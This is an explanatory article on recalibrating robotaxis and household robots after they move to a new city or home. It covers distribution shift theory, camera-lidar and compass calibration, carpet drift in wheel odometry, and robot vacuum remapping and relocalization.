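# Recalibrating driverless cars and home robots after a move to a new place

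## What changes when a robot moves, and what recalibration means

Driverless cars and household robots depend heavily on the places their makers prepared them for. Engineers train the software on recordings from particular streets or rooms, and many of these machines also navigate with a stored map of one area. Relocation means using such a robot, or a new copy of its software, in a city or home where its makers did not train it and its owner did not set it up. The old location is the source place and the new one is the target place. Performance often falls after the move. Recalibration is any deliberate adjustment made afterward. It includes at least five operations, which differ in what they can repair and who can perform them.

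In November 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo began running driverless cars in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando due to follow within weeks. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares the cars' driving in each new city with an established baseline, adjusts the software where local conditions require it, and includes the changes in its regular software releases.

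A family that takes its robot vacuum to a new flat has much less to do. According to iRobot's *Guide to ClearView™ LiDAR Maps*, a Roomba's owner taps a plus sign in the phone app, and the robot drives round the rooms to make a new map.

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run copies of one program, so a correction that Waymo makes for Miami can also reach cars in other cities. This helps if the correction applies generally but is a hazard if it suits only Miami, so a new release needs testing in the places where the cars already worked. The vacuum stores its map locally, so a bad map spoils the cleaning of only one home, and the owner can delete it and start over. Most robots combine shared software with local information. A robotaxi may also use a map of its city, and the vacuum left the factory already able to avoid stairs.

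### The parts of the robot

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous machine as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Relocation requires a finer division because it can affect two parts of the same stage very differently. For example, a map of the old city is useless in the new one, while a pedestrian detector may lose only a little accuracy.

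| Part | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, laser reflections, radar echoes, wheel turns | Images, distances and speeds |
| Map and localization | Sensor readings and a stored map | The robot's position and heading, with the lanes or walls around it |
| Object recognition | Images and distances | Named objects and their positions |
| Prediction and planning (cars) or manipulation policy (home robots) | Objects, map, and a destination or instruction | A path and speed, or movements of arm and gripper |
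| Confidence estimate | Outputs and internal signals of the learned parts | A score for how likely an output is to be right |
| Operating limits | Location, road type, weather, time of day | Permission to run, or an order to stop or stay out |

A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving policy in simulation. The policy takes in the car's speed and goal, the nearby vehicles and the edges of the road and its lanes, and it outputs a small change in position and heading ten times a second.

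Some household robots combine several rows of the table in one neural network. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Told to clean a bedroom, the network first writes out a smaller task, such as picking up the pillow, and then produces one second of joint movements in 50 steps. Because one network does all of this, retraining it to recognize more objects may also change how the robot moves.

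A driverless car's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the roads, areas, weather and speeds in which it may run. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside these limits. They give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. Chinese signs are outside the car's limits, but the detector may also miss a rare European sign, which is within them, because few of its training images contained one. Relocation can cause both problems. The second is harder to notice, because a sign that is rare in one city may be common in the next, and the car can encounter it without leaving its permitted area.

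### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learned system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Let x be the sensor data and y the right answer, such as an object's name or the correct next action. Pairs (x, y) occur with probability pₛ(x, y) in the source place and pₜ(x, y) in the target place. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which these two distributions differ, and classify shifts by what stays fixed. They did so partly because the field's terms were inconsistent. They found "covariate shift" used both for cases where p(y | x) changes and for cases where it doesn't.

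In their scheme, covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. A pedestrian detector from a dry, sunny city may encounter people in heavy coats under umbrellas, and a robot in a new kitchen may encounter mugs of unfamiliar shapes on a dark worktop, but the correct labels are still "pedestrian" and "mug". Unlabelled recordings from the target place help here because they show which inputs have become common. One classical remedy weights each training example by pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) and retrains the model. It works poorly when the places differ a lot, because a handful of source examples then receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

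Label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Cyclists may be three times as common in the target city and look like cyclists anywhere. A home may have four cats where the training homes had few, so a dark lump on the carpet is more often an animal. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

pₜ(y | x) ∝ pₛ(y | x) × pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)

Suppose a detector gives a blurred shape a 30% chance of being a cyclist, in a city where cyclists made up 10% of such shapes. If they make up 30% in the new city, the right figure for the same image is about 62%. So p(y | x) also changes here, but only by a factor that engineers can calculate once they know the new frequencies. The formula fails for a class that was absent from the source place, such as a type of vehicle found only in the target country, because pₛ(y) is then zero.

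Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule, so the same x calls for a different y. On an empty, unmarked road, a car should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. A mug on a desk belongs in the dishwasher in one home, while in another its owner wants it left alone. A less obvious example comes from Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, who told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that solid and flashing emergency lights mean different things in different cities.

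More unlabelled scenes cannot correct a concept shift. A thousand more photographs of empty roads in Singapore would help estimate p(x), but they wouldn't show which side to drive on. That information has to come from people, rules or consequences. Video of ordinary traffic contains some of it because the other cars keep left, but their drivers are in effect supplying the labels. Waymo has used people in Tokyo, where traffic also keeps left. It reports that taxi drivers from the firm Nihon Kotsu have been driving its cars around the city to provide data for adapting the software. Wang and colleagues used rules and consequences. They gave their simulator a map of the target city, including the direction of traffic, and rewarded the policy for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road. For a policy moved from Boston to Singapore, this training raised the share of simulated trips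 that reached the goal from 42% to over 90%, without using recordings of local human driving.

Real moves rarely fit the definitions neatly. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain under covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but the side of the road people drive on differs too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention the case where p(x) and p(y | x) both change, but only for completeness, and call it rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. This case is normal for a robot that moves to another country. The Singapore result suggests that they were too pessimistic about cases where a map or a rulebook supplies information missing from the images.

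*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of practical research problems, illustrates distribution shift with a cleaning robot that moves from factory floors to an office. The robot's harsh cleaning materials could do damage there, and it might try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet. The survey says a relocated system should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. It also cautions against simply assuming covariate shift, in which the inputs change but p(y | x) stays the same. Checking that assumption requires correct answers from the new place, which the system lacks, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

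### A bound on the error after a move

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classical result on how badly a classifier can do after such a change. Let H be the set of classifiers a learner can choose from, h any one of them, and εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) its error rates in the source and target places. Then

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A classifier's error in the new place is at most its error in the old place, plus a measure of how different the inputs from the two places look, plus the combined error of the best single classifier for both places.

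Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one place than in the other. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs in H. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Engineers can estimate the distance roughly by training a classifier to tell source images from target images; the more easily it succeeds, the larger the distance. With finite samples, the full theorem adds a margin for estimation error, which shrinks as more recordings are collected.

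The remaining term is λ = εₛ(h\*) + εₜ(h\*), where h\* is the classifier in H that makes this sum smallest. The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree in the target place. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source place by at most ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement rate in the source place is at most the sum of their error rates there.

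λ indicates whether one classifier could work in both places. With a source error of 2%, a half-distance of 5% and λ at 1%, the target error cannot exceed 8%. If the same input requires opposite answers in the two places, λ is large, and no amount of training in the source place will produce a classifier that works in the target. A company can measure the source error and estimate the distance by driving through the new city with the cameras on, but λ stays unknown until somebody supplies correct answers for inputs from the target place. Engineers can sometimes reduce λ by changing the inputs. If the inputs include which side of the road to drive on, one function can in principle drive in both Boston and Singapore, provided its training covered both settings.

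Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm cannot, in general, replace the labels. In one of their examples, source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable by the distance above, and the covariate-shift assumption technically holds because no point occurs in both. Yet the best classifier for the source is wrong on nearly every target point. They proved that, without labelled target examples, covariate shift guarantees nothing unless the distance and λ are both small. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses the difficulty of comparing p(y | x) when the two places share no inputs, as in that example. It pairs source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport,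 a method of matching two distributions at the least total cost, and compares the labels within each pair.

These are results about classifiers with two possible answers. A car's mistakes also change what it meets next, and the bound leaves that out.

### Five operations under one name

Sensor calibration means measuring where each sensor sits on the robot and how its readings convert to physical quantities. Moving to a new place does not by itself change either of these, but a knock in the removal van can, and so can putting the same software in a different body. When Waymo began autonomous driving with its Hyundai IONIQ 5 fleet, it kept a specialist aboard to validate the technology on the new vehicle. The company does most of this work, although some robots can check their own alignment as they move.

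Rebuilding a map is the operation owners know best. The owner of a robot vacuum starts the mapping and the robot surveys the home, while in a robotaxi service the company is responsible for the map.

Updating model weights means changing the numbers that a neural network learned in training. Three terms describe how far this goes:

- Zero-shot use involves no training or tuning on data from the target place at all. Physical Intelligence tested its model this way, in homes absent from the training data.
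- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, usually from the target place. It is normally the company's job, since it takes computing power and examples with right answers. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a close relative, training on source and target examples together, and showed that the best weighting depends on the distance between the places and on how many examples there are of each.
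- Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it runs, using only the unlabelled data it encounters. The robot can do this alone, but it is as powerless against concept shift as any other method without labels.

Confidence thresholds determine when a robot acts by itself and when it slows down, stops or asks for help. Suppose recognitions that scored above 0.9 were right 99 times in 100 in the source place, and the company let the robot act on them. If they are right only 90 times in 100 in the target place, the old threshold lets through ten times as many errors. Raising it would reduce the errors, but the robot would stop and call for help more often. The company also has to do this work, because finding the new threshold requires checked examples from the target place.

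Narrowing a robot's operating limits keeps it out of situations it handles badly without changing its abilities. Companies do this routinely. Panigrahi told Koopman that the London service would start with a few cars in a smaller area than the one Waymo was already testing in. An owner who draws a keep-out zone around a tangle of television cables does much the same for a robot vacuum. For cars, regulators also have a say. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of new rules from the state's motor vehicle department, included a separate application for driverless testing permit holders who want to change their operating parameters. The department finalized the rules on April 28, 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The rules also let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it,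 the trucking site CDLLife reported.

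## Sensor alignment after a move

A move doesn't misalign a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) unless something shifts it on the robot's body. A knock in transport can do this, and so can a repair, since a mechanic who replaces a windscreen may refit the camera behind it at a slightly different angle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-facing sensors, distinguishes abrupt misalignment after a shock or repair from gradual misalignment caused by ageing and vibration. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations*, add thermal expansion to the causes, so a car's sensors could drift slightly out of alignment after a move from a cold city to a hot one.

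Some sensors also give different readings in a new place while perfectly aligned. Compasses and wheel counters are examples, and they need other remedies.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic calibration

Intrinsic calibration measures a sensor's internal geometry. For a camera this includes the focal length, which the software needs in order to convert a pixel into a direction. Extrinsic calibration measures where the sensor sits and which way it points, relative to the vehicle or to another sensor. It takes three distances and three angles, which are roll (tilting sideways), pitch (tilting up or down) and yaw (turning left or right).

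If a sensor detects a point at position p_S in its own coordinates, the point's position in the vehicle's coordinates is

p_V = R p_S + t

Here R is the rotation matrix built from the three angles, and t is the sensor's position on the vehicle. To place a lidar point on a camera image, the software converts the point from lidar to camera coordinates with a transform of the same form, multiplies by the camera's intrinsic matrix K, and divides by depth. Ou and colleagues treat K as normally fixed and the extrinsic transform as the part that drifts.

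An error of 2 cm in t displaces every object by 2 cm, but the effect of an error in R grows with distance. Suppose a lidar has turned by 0.5° in yaw and the software still uses the old R. An object 50 m straight ahead should have the coordinates (50, 0), but the software puts it at (50 cos 0.5°, 50 sin 0.5°), about 0.44 m to one side. At 100 m the displacement is 0.87 m, and a 2° error at that distance would make it 3.5 m, roughly the width of a motorway lane. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes how, at high speed, a car ahead may appear to be in the neighbouring lane, or a car alongside may appear to be in the robot's own lane and cause needless braking.

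They also showed why it isn't enough to compare the sensors with each other. In tests with four object detectors on the public driving dataset nuScenes, they turned either the lidar by 3° or the camera by 3° the other way. The mismatch between the two sensors was the same both times, but detection suffered mainly when the lidar was off. And if a knock shifts a roof rack that carries both sensors, the sensors can stay aligned with each other while both point the wrong way.

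### Readings that depend on the place

A robot's electronic compass, or magnetometer, computes its heading from the horizontal components of the magnetic field:

heading = arctan(B_y / B_x) ± D

The declination, D, is the local angle between magnetic and true north. It differs from country to country, but software can look it up. Distortion from steel is harder to correct. *Use of Earth's Magnetic Field for Mitigating Gyroscope Errors* (Afzal, Renaudin and Lachapelle, 2011) reports heading errors of up to 130° from surveys of indoor and outdoor sites. According to *Magnetic-Map-Matching-Aided Pedestrian Navigation Using Outlier Mitigation*, a building's steel frame distorts the field differently at each spot, so no single correction works for a whole house.

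The magnetometer also has a bias, which travels with the robot. It is usually removed by rotating the sensor on one spot in a uniform field. The readings then lie on a sphere, and the offset of its centre from zero is the bias. Vallivaara, Dong and Arslan (2024), in *Saying goodbyes to rotating your phone*, instead estimate the bias during mapping. Their software tracks 5,000 guesses at the path travelled, each with its own magnetic map and bias estimate. When a guess returns to a spot it has already mapped, the software uses the mismatch to correct the bias, and it gives less weight to guesses whose maps contradict themselves. In a shopping mall in Edinburgh, the method came within about 5 microteslas per axis of a phone's own calibration after 90 to 170 seconds. The Earth's field there is around 50 microteslas.

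Wheel odometry estimates distance and turning from the rotation of the wheels, and carpet interferes with it because the fibres lean in one direction, the grain. Goel, Eade and colleagues (2015), in *Carpet Drift Estimation Using Differential Sensors or Visual Measurements*, an iRobot patent, explain that a robot moving with the grain travels farther than its wheels register, and less far when it moves against the grain. Their remedy compares the wheels with a gyroscope, which measures the rotation of the body. If the wheels register distances d_l and d_r and stand L apart, they imply a turn of (d_r − d_l)/L. For carpet drift of strength c at an angle θ to the axle, the gyroscope's figure differs from this by

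(|d_r| − |d_l|) c sin θ / L

The robot drives round an arc of at least 180°. As θ changes, the difference rises and falls like a sine wave, and its peak gives the direction of the grain. The robot can't spin on the spot, because the wheels would travel equal distances and the difference would vanish. In the patent, the robot repeats the estimate after a set distance or when it meets an obstacle, so the owner wouldn't need to do anything after laying a new rug.

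Wheel slip also varies among hard floors. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) reports clearly distinct slip on five indoor surfaces. But part of the odometry error comes from the robot itself and remains after a move. Tribelhorn and Dodds, in *Evaluating the Roomba*, tested early models and found raw odometry errors of 11.5% in distance and 12.4% in angle. Fitting a correction to each robot cut these to 2.9% and 6.1%. Such a correction remains useful in a new home, unlike an estimate of carpet drift.

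Ice and snow can make a car's wheel-based odometry inaccurate. *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) compared methods on roads in Toronto. Without slip, wheel-based odometry was as accurate as the best radar and lidar methods, whichever recordings the researchers had used to calibrate it. During a snowstorm, the same car's wheels slipped, so their speed no longer matched the car's, and recalibrating them on dry tarmac would not have corrected the error.

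A robot vacuum's cliff sensors point at the floor and use infrared light to detect stairs. Very dark material reflects little of this light, so a black carpet can look like a drop. Roborock, a vacuum maker, says this is why its robots may not clean dark carpet. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* describes the same limitation, though eufy says elsewhere that the surface has to be almost pitch-black. To prevent falls, Tapo, TP-Link's smart-home brand, tells owners with black floors to block the stairs before the robot makes its map and then to mark no-go zones. eufy says owners whose homes have no drops can cover the sensors with light-coloured tape. They should remove the tape before taking the robot to a house with stairs.

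Light and weather affect cameras and lidars even when their alignment hasn't changed. iFixit, a repair site, advises owners of camera-guided vacuums to leave enough light on or use a night mode. Outdoors, falling snow and airborne dust can reflect laser pulses before the pulses reach an object, which creates false points, and fog weakens the reflected pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists fog together with a misaligned sensor as a compound fault that stops software from combining camera and lidar data correctly, and realignment would fix only the misalignment.

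### Calibration in a workshop

The most accurate methods use a target of known size. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, used a metal checkerboard with 80 mm squares. Their procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Let the sensors warm up for at least an hour, and synchronize their clocks.
2. Move the board slowly in front of the camera and lidar, varying its distance, height and tilt.
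3. Compute the board's position and tilt from each camera image.
4. Search for the R and t that best match the pattern of strong and weak laser returns to the black and white squares.
5. Test the result on observations left out of the search.

On six rigs of identical design, this calibration estimated the lidar's position with an average error of 7.57 mm. The cause was small errors in the vertical angles of the lidars' laser beams. Correcting those angles reduced the average to 3.04 mm but hardly changed the agreement between camera and lidar on the board, so a technician who checked only that agreement would have missed the fault. The offsets also differed from one lidar to the next, so when a company enters a new city with more cars of the same model, each car needs its own calibration, even if the software is identical.

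Simpler targets would make the job easier for a local garage. Li, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets*, automated the detection of a plain board for factories and after-sales service. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* (2026) tested an electronic display as the target. Its mean rotation errors on three devices were 1.21°, 0.29° and 2.79°, measured indirectly by calibrating two cameras to the same lidar and comparing the cameras. Only the 0.29° error is below the half degree in the worked example.

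### Calibration from ordinary driving

Tesla's cars calibrate their own cameras on the road. After a camera has moved, a technician or the owner clears the old calibration and then drives the car manually. Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras* says that calibration usually takes 20 to 25 miles, and that owners should contact the company only if the car hasn't finished after 100 miles in suitable conditions. Tesla's service document *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot* says that some cameras also need a separate pitch check after replacement. Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, has limited functions until calibration is complete.

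Camera calibration needs clear markings at least two lanes over on each side, ideally on a highway with five or more lanes and little traffic. Tesla doesn't explain the geometry in its instructions, but parallel lines on a straight road converge at a point in the image whose position depends on the camera's yaw and pitch. Narrow streets with worn lane markings in a new town can therefore slow the correction of a misalignment, though the new town doesn't cause it.

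Methods that align a lidar with a camera from ordinary scenes have improved, but their errors are still large compared with those of workshop calibration. Ou and colleagues trained a neural network to recover the extrinsic transform between the two sensors after deliberately offsetting it by up to 15° and 15 cm. The remaining error averaged 0.43° and 2.2 cm on KITTI, a dataset of German roads, and 0.37° and 0.5 cm on nuScenes. An error of 0.43° entirely in yaw would displace an object 50 m away by 0.38 m. The network came within 1° and 2.5 cm in 98% of cases on nuScenes but only 55% on KITTI, where the test recordings differ more from the training recordings. This suggests that a learned calibration method can itself suffer from distribution shift.

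Small errors are harder to correct safely. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested a non-learned method that lines up edges in one image with jumps in lidar distance. It increased the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24°. Leaves, shadows and road texture also have edges, and in 93% of the mild cases they examined, the search settled on a wrong alignment that scored better than the true one. When the initial misalignment was severe, combining 20 frames reduced the rotation error by 2.52° but increased the position error by 0.177 m.

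Ma and Yan then added a guard that accepted a correction only if repeated searches agreed and stayed consistent over time. It accepted no corrections in the final test on 15 recordings, which was the better outcome because applying every correction made the car's estimated path less accurate. Their result concerns one fairly simple method and doesn't refute the work of Ou and colleagues, who started with much larger errors. Still, a network that leaves an average error of 0.4° could improve the alignment of a lidar knocked 10° askew but worsen that of one that had drifted by only 0.2°.

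### Checking a home robot

Tapo's check of the cliff sensors takes a minute. The owner wipes them with a damp cloth, turns the robot upside down and presses Start. The main wheels should spin briefly and stop, and an alarm should sound. This confirms that the robot reacts when there is no floor beneath it. It doesn't show whether the robot will treat a black rug in the new home as a drop, so the owner still has to watch it cross the rug. A robot with an arm also needs its cameras checked, because learned manipulation policies can be sensitive to small changes in viewpoint.

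### When to recalibrate

| Event | What to do about the sensors |
|---|---|
| New address, no knocks or repairs | Leave the alignment alone |
| New or refitted camera, lidar or windscreen | Recalibrate |
| Hard knock in transport | Check, and recalibrate if the alignment is off |
| Same software in another vehicle | Calibrate that vehicle separately |
| Software update | Recalibrate if the maker requires it, as Tesla sometimes does |
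| Much hotter or colder climate | Check for drift |
| New country | Update the compass declination |
| New carpet | Re-estimate wheel drift |
| Black floor near stairs | Block the stairs and set no-go zones |

In an on-screen warning quoted by Not a Tesla App, Tesla tells owners to clear the camera calibration only if a windscreen or camera replacement has moved the cameras. An owner who clears it just because of a new address could lose Autopilot for up to 100 miles with no benefit.

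Sensors can also drift out of alignment gradually, without a single event to signal it. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus et al., 2025) therefore proposes a small network that continuously checks whether the camera and lidar are still aligned and triggers recalibration when they are not. FlowCalib checks whether the lidar is still aligned with the vehicle. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should approach in straight lines, but a turned lidar makes them appear to slide sideways.

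FlowCalib classified 81% of test samples correctly, and 90% of those with errors between 2° and 5°. It caught only 25% of errors in pitch alone, which shift the scene uniformly up or down. It also raised a false alarm on 26% of samples from lidars within 0.4° of correct alignment. With false alarms this common, it is better to respond to a single alarm by collecting more readings or booking a workshop check than by letting the car rewrite its own calibration.

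## Maps and localization in a new place

After a move, a robot's old map can't help it work out where it is, even if its sensors are perfectly aligned. A robot vacuum can make a new map in about half an hour. A driverless car that relies on an HD map has to wait until its company has surveyed the new city, unless its software can map the lanes from its cameras as it drives.

### How a robot vacuum makes its map

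On its first run in a new home, a robot vacuum needs a map to work out its position, but it also needs its position to place walls correctly on the map. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) methods estimate both together. Some vacuums do this with lidar, while others use a camera and visual landmarks, such as the picture frames, windows, ceiling fans and lights listed in iRobot's *Guide to Imprint™ Smart Maps*.

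Localization is easier to follow if the map is already finished. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, describe a method that guided two robots through crowded museums. It is a form of Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for every position and heading l on the map. Engineers call this set of probabilities the belief, Bel(l). The filter alternates between two steps:

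Predict: Bel⁻(l) = ∫ P(l | a, l′) Bel(l′) dl′

Correct: Bel(l) = α P(s | l) Bel⁻(l)

Here a is the movement measured by the wheels, l′ is the position before it, and s is a sensor reading. P(l | a, l′) is the chance that the movement took the robot from l′ to l, allowing for wheel slip. P(s | l) is the chance of getting that reading at l if the map is right. The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Predicting spreads the belief out because the wheels measure movement imprecisely, and correcting usually narrows it again.

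Fox and colleagues explain the idea with a robot in a corridor of identical doors. A similar example with numbers is a circular corridor of ten squares, with doors at squares 2, 3 and 7. The sensor reports a door 80% of the time when the robot is at one and 10% of the time when it isn't. Each square starts with a 10% probability of being the robot's location. A first report of a door raises squares 2, 3 and 7 to 26% each. The robot moves forward exactly one square, and the sensor reports a door again. Both reports are likely only if the robot started at square 2, so square 3 now has a probability of 63%, and no other square has more than 8%.

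Their software stored the belief on a grid with cells of 10 to 40 cm and headings 2° or 5° apart. With 20 cm cells and 5° steps, a flat of 70 m² would need about 126,000 probabilities. Monte Carlo localization takes less computation because it tracks a limited number of guesses, called particles. A Kalman filter takes even less, but it assumes a single bell-shaped belief, so it generally must be given the robot's starting position and can't recover once its estimate is badly wrong.

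During mapping, any error in the robot's estimated position also misplaces the walls, and the errors accumulate with distance. Loop closure limits this. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, such as the hallway by the dock, the software recognizes the place and compares the current position estimate with the earlier one. If the two are 40 cm apart, for example, it adjusts the positions recorded in between until the estimates match, and the walls move with them. If the software confuses two similar places, such as two bedrooms, it can merge them on the map. Wheel slip can also add spaces that don't exist. According to iRobot, a stuck Roomba whose wheels can still turn may add a long, narrow hallway to the map.

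### The kidnapped robot problem

In the kidnapped robot problem, a standard test of localization, someone moves a running robot to another place, and the software receives no signal that it has been moved. Fox and colleagues distinguish this from the easier wake-up robot problem, in which the software receives that signal but not the robot's new location. An owner can avoid the harder problem after moving house by starting a new map in the app.

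Kidnapping is difficult because the correction step multiplies the old belief. Suppose the filter gives the kitchen a probability of nearly 1 and the bedroom, where the robot actually is, a probability of one in a million. If each new reading is ten times as likely in the bedroom as in the kitchen, it takes six readings for the two rooms to become about equally probable. If the bedroom's probability is exactly zero, or no particles remain there, more readings will not help.

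In a new home, no position on the old map is right. The constant α can hide this because it makes the probabilities add up to 1 even when every position fits the readings badly, so the software also needs to check how well the best position fits. *SLAP* (2015), a paper on robot navigation under uncertainty, adds a "lost" signal that switches on when readings repeatedly fail to match the expected position. The software then spreads the belief almost evenly over the map and starts the search again.

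Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026), in *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, tested how well a small iRobot research robot could find its location again after being moved. They moved it to ten positions in each of three places, shifted furniture where possible, and had people stand nearby. They compared their method with a widely used Monte Carlo program, which they set to search the whole map as soon as they put the robot down.

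| Place | Monte Carlo program | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 20 m² | 7 of 10, averaging 59 seconds | 10 of 10, under 1 second |
| Apartment, 70 m² | 2 of 10, averaging 57 seconds | 10 of 10, averaging 12 seconds |
| Office floor, 600 m² | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, averaging 16 seconds |

The new method uses only 16 distance measurements at a time. It divides all possible positions and headings into boxes, discards every box that fits too few of the measurements, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. As the robot moves, the method uses odometry to pick the most likely candidate. In *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) located a stationary robot from a single lidar scan, with a success rate about 27 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

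In all these tests the robot was still somewhere on its map. Bilevich and colleagues require only about 70% to 80% of the measurements to fit the map, because people and moved furniture block some of them. That tolerance helps in a rearranged flat, but it probably also makes the robot more likely to mistake a room in a different home for one on the old map.

### The first run in a new home

The better outcome is for matching to fail outright. According to iRobot, a camera-guided Roomba that recognizes an unmapped area creates a second map at the end of the job. Ecovacs, which makes Deebot vacuums, warns on its help page *Missing maps* that when positioning fails, the map becomes unavailable and the robot makes a temporary one before cleaning. The map of the new home then has no room names or barriers, but the robot can clean there.

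A false match is worse, and it can happen because two flats in the same block may have the same floor plan and many bedrooms are plain rectangles. The software stores no-go zones as map coordinates, so if it places the robot 3 m from its true position, every zone is off by 3 m. A heading error of 90° rotates all the zones by the same angle. The zone that protected the pet's bowl may now cover an empty part of the new living room and leave the bowl unprotected. The cliff sensors should still stop the robot at the stairs if nothing is covering them.

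Maps of different floors can get mixed up in a similar way. In *Have lost the ability to create rooms*, a post on Roborock's forum, an owner says their son ran the vacuum upstairs without first making a new map. This caused problems on the main floor, so the owner deleted that floor's map and made another.

iRobot suggests a check for a Roomba that enters a keep-out zone. The owner first makes sure that the zone is in the right place, the lights are on, the camera is clean and the robot has started from its dock. If the trouble continues, the owner sends the robot to one named room. A robot that can't get there doesn't know where it is on the map, and the remedy is to delete the map and make another. Zones should also be slightly larger than seems necessary, because the robot may be off by an inch or two even when localization works.

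### What owners should do

In a new home, iRobot recommends opening all the doors, clearing the floor and leaving the robot alone during the mapping run. Picking it up or moving the dock can leave the map incomplete. The owner then corrects the room divisions and redraws the zones.

Owners can't set no-go zones before the first run, because the app has no map to draw them on. An owner in *Robot vacuum*, a thread on the forum of the device maker Wyze, complains that the robot has to visit all the places where it gets into trouble before anyone can mark them. iRobot's camera-guided j series also turns off obstacle recognition during a mapping run, so owners have to remove cables and pet waste beforehand. The lidar-based Plus 500 and Max 700 keep it on.

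Whether to delete the old map depends on the model and on whether the robot will return to the old place. Many camera-guided Roombas can store ten maps, and lidar models store three or five and erase the oldest when they run out of room. The i3, i4 and i5 hold only one, so iRobot tells their owners to delete it before mapping another space. Someone who takes the robot to a holiday home may want to keep both maps if the model can. After a permanent move, deleting the old map prevents the robot from mistaking the new place for the old one. A factory reset also erases the map, and iRobot offers no way to save it first.

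Lidar maps may also include places the robot can see but can't enter, such as a garden behind a glass door. iRobot's app can't delete these phantom rooms, so it suggests splitting them off and labelling them. Mirrors can create false barriers or confusing layouts.

Moving only the dock can cause trouble because many vacuums use it as a reference point. A Wyze vacuum returns to the dock's old location, so Wyze's *Do I have to reset the map* tells owners to reset the map. In the forum thread *S6max lost after moving dock/base ?*, Roborock's support staff suggest starting a cleaning run from the dock, letting the robot travel about a metre, sending it back and checking whether the dock has moved on the map. They suggest deleting the map only if this fails. The accepted answer in *Moving charging station*, a thread on TP-Link's forum, is to dock a Tapo vacuum at the new location without remapping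 the home.

Small changes to the furniture usually need no action. According to Narwal's *When Should You Remap Your Robot Vacuum?*, most of the company's models adjust to a moved side table during normal cleaning, but Narwal advises making a new map after an owner moves a sofa or bookshelf, removes a wall or adds a piano. If the map becomes distorted, Ecovacs' *What should I do if my robot is experiencing map confusion* recommends restoring the saved version, with its rooms and settings, before deleting anything.

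### HD maps for a new city

A driverless car company needs people to help make its first map of a new place. Waymo (2020) described sending people to drive its sensor-equipped cars down every street so that the lidar could build a three-dimensional picture. The company processed the recordings into a map of lane lines, traffic signals and speed limits, then tested it before releasing it to the fleet. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) also lists kerb heights and intersection widths among the map's contents. According to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), people have to annotate the road geometry in such maps by hand to the centimetre, arrange it into routes and check the result. Waymo still has a team for this work, according to one of its job advertisements.

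The survey also records local rules that a camera might miss. San Francisco has marked safety zones where passengers board buses and streetcars, and cars generally may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped in one. Waymo added these zones to its map and marked which gaps in the kerb were real driveways, because some shops have roller shutters that look like garage doors. This information helps correct concept shift.

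A car locates itself on its HD map much as the vacuum does, by predicting its movement and then correcting the estimate with sensor readings. Its initial position is easier to find because satellite positioning narrows the search to a few streets or less. But satellite signals are unreliable in tunnels and between tall buildings, and an error of a few metres can put the car in the wrong lane, so it must also match its sensor readings to the map to find its precise position.

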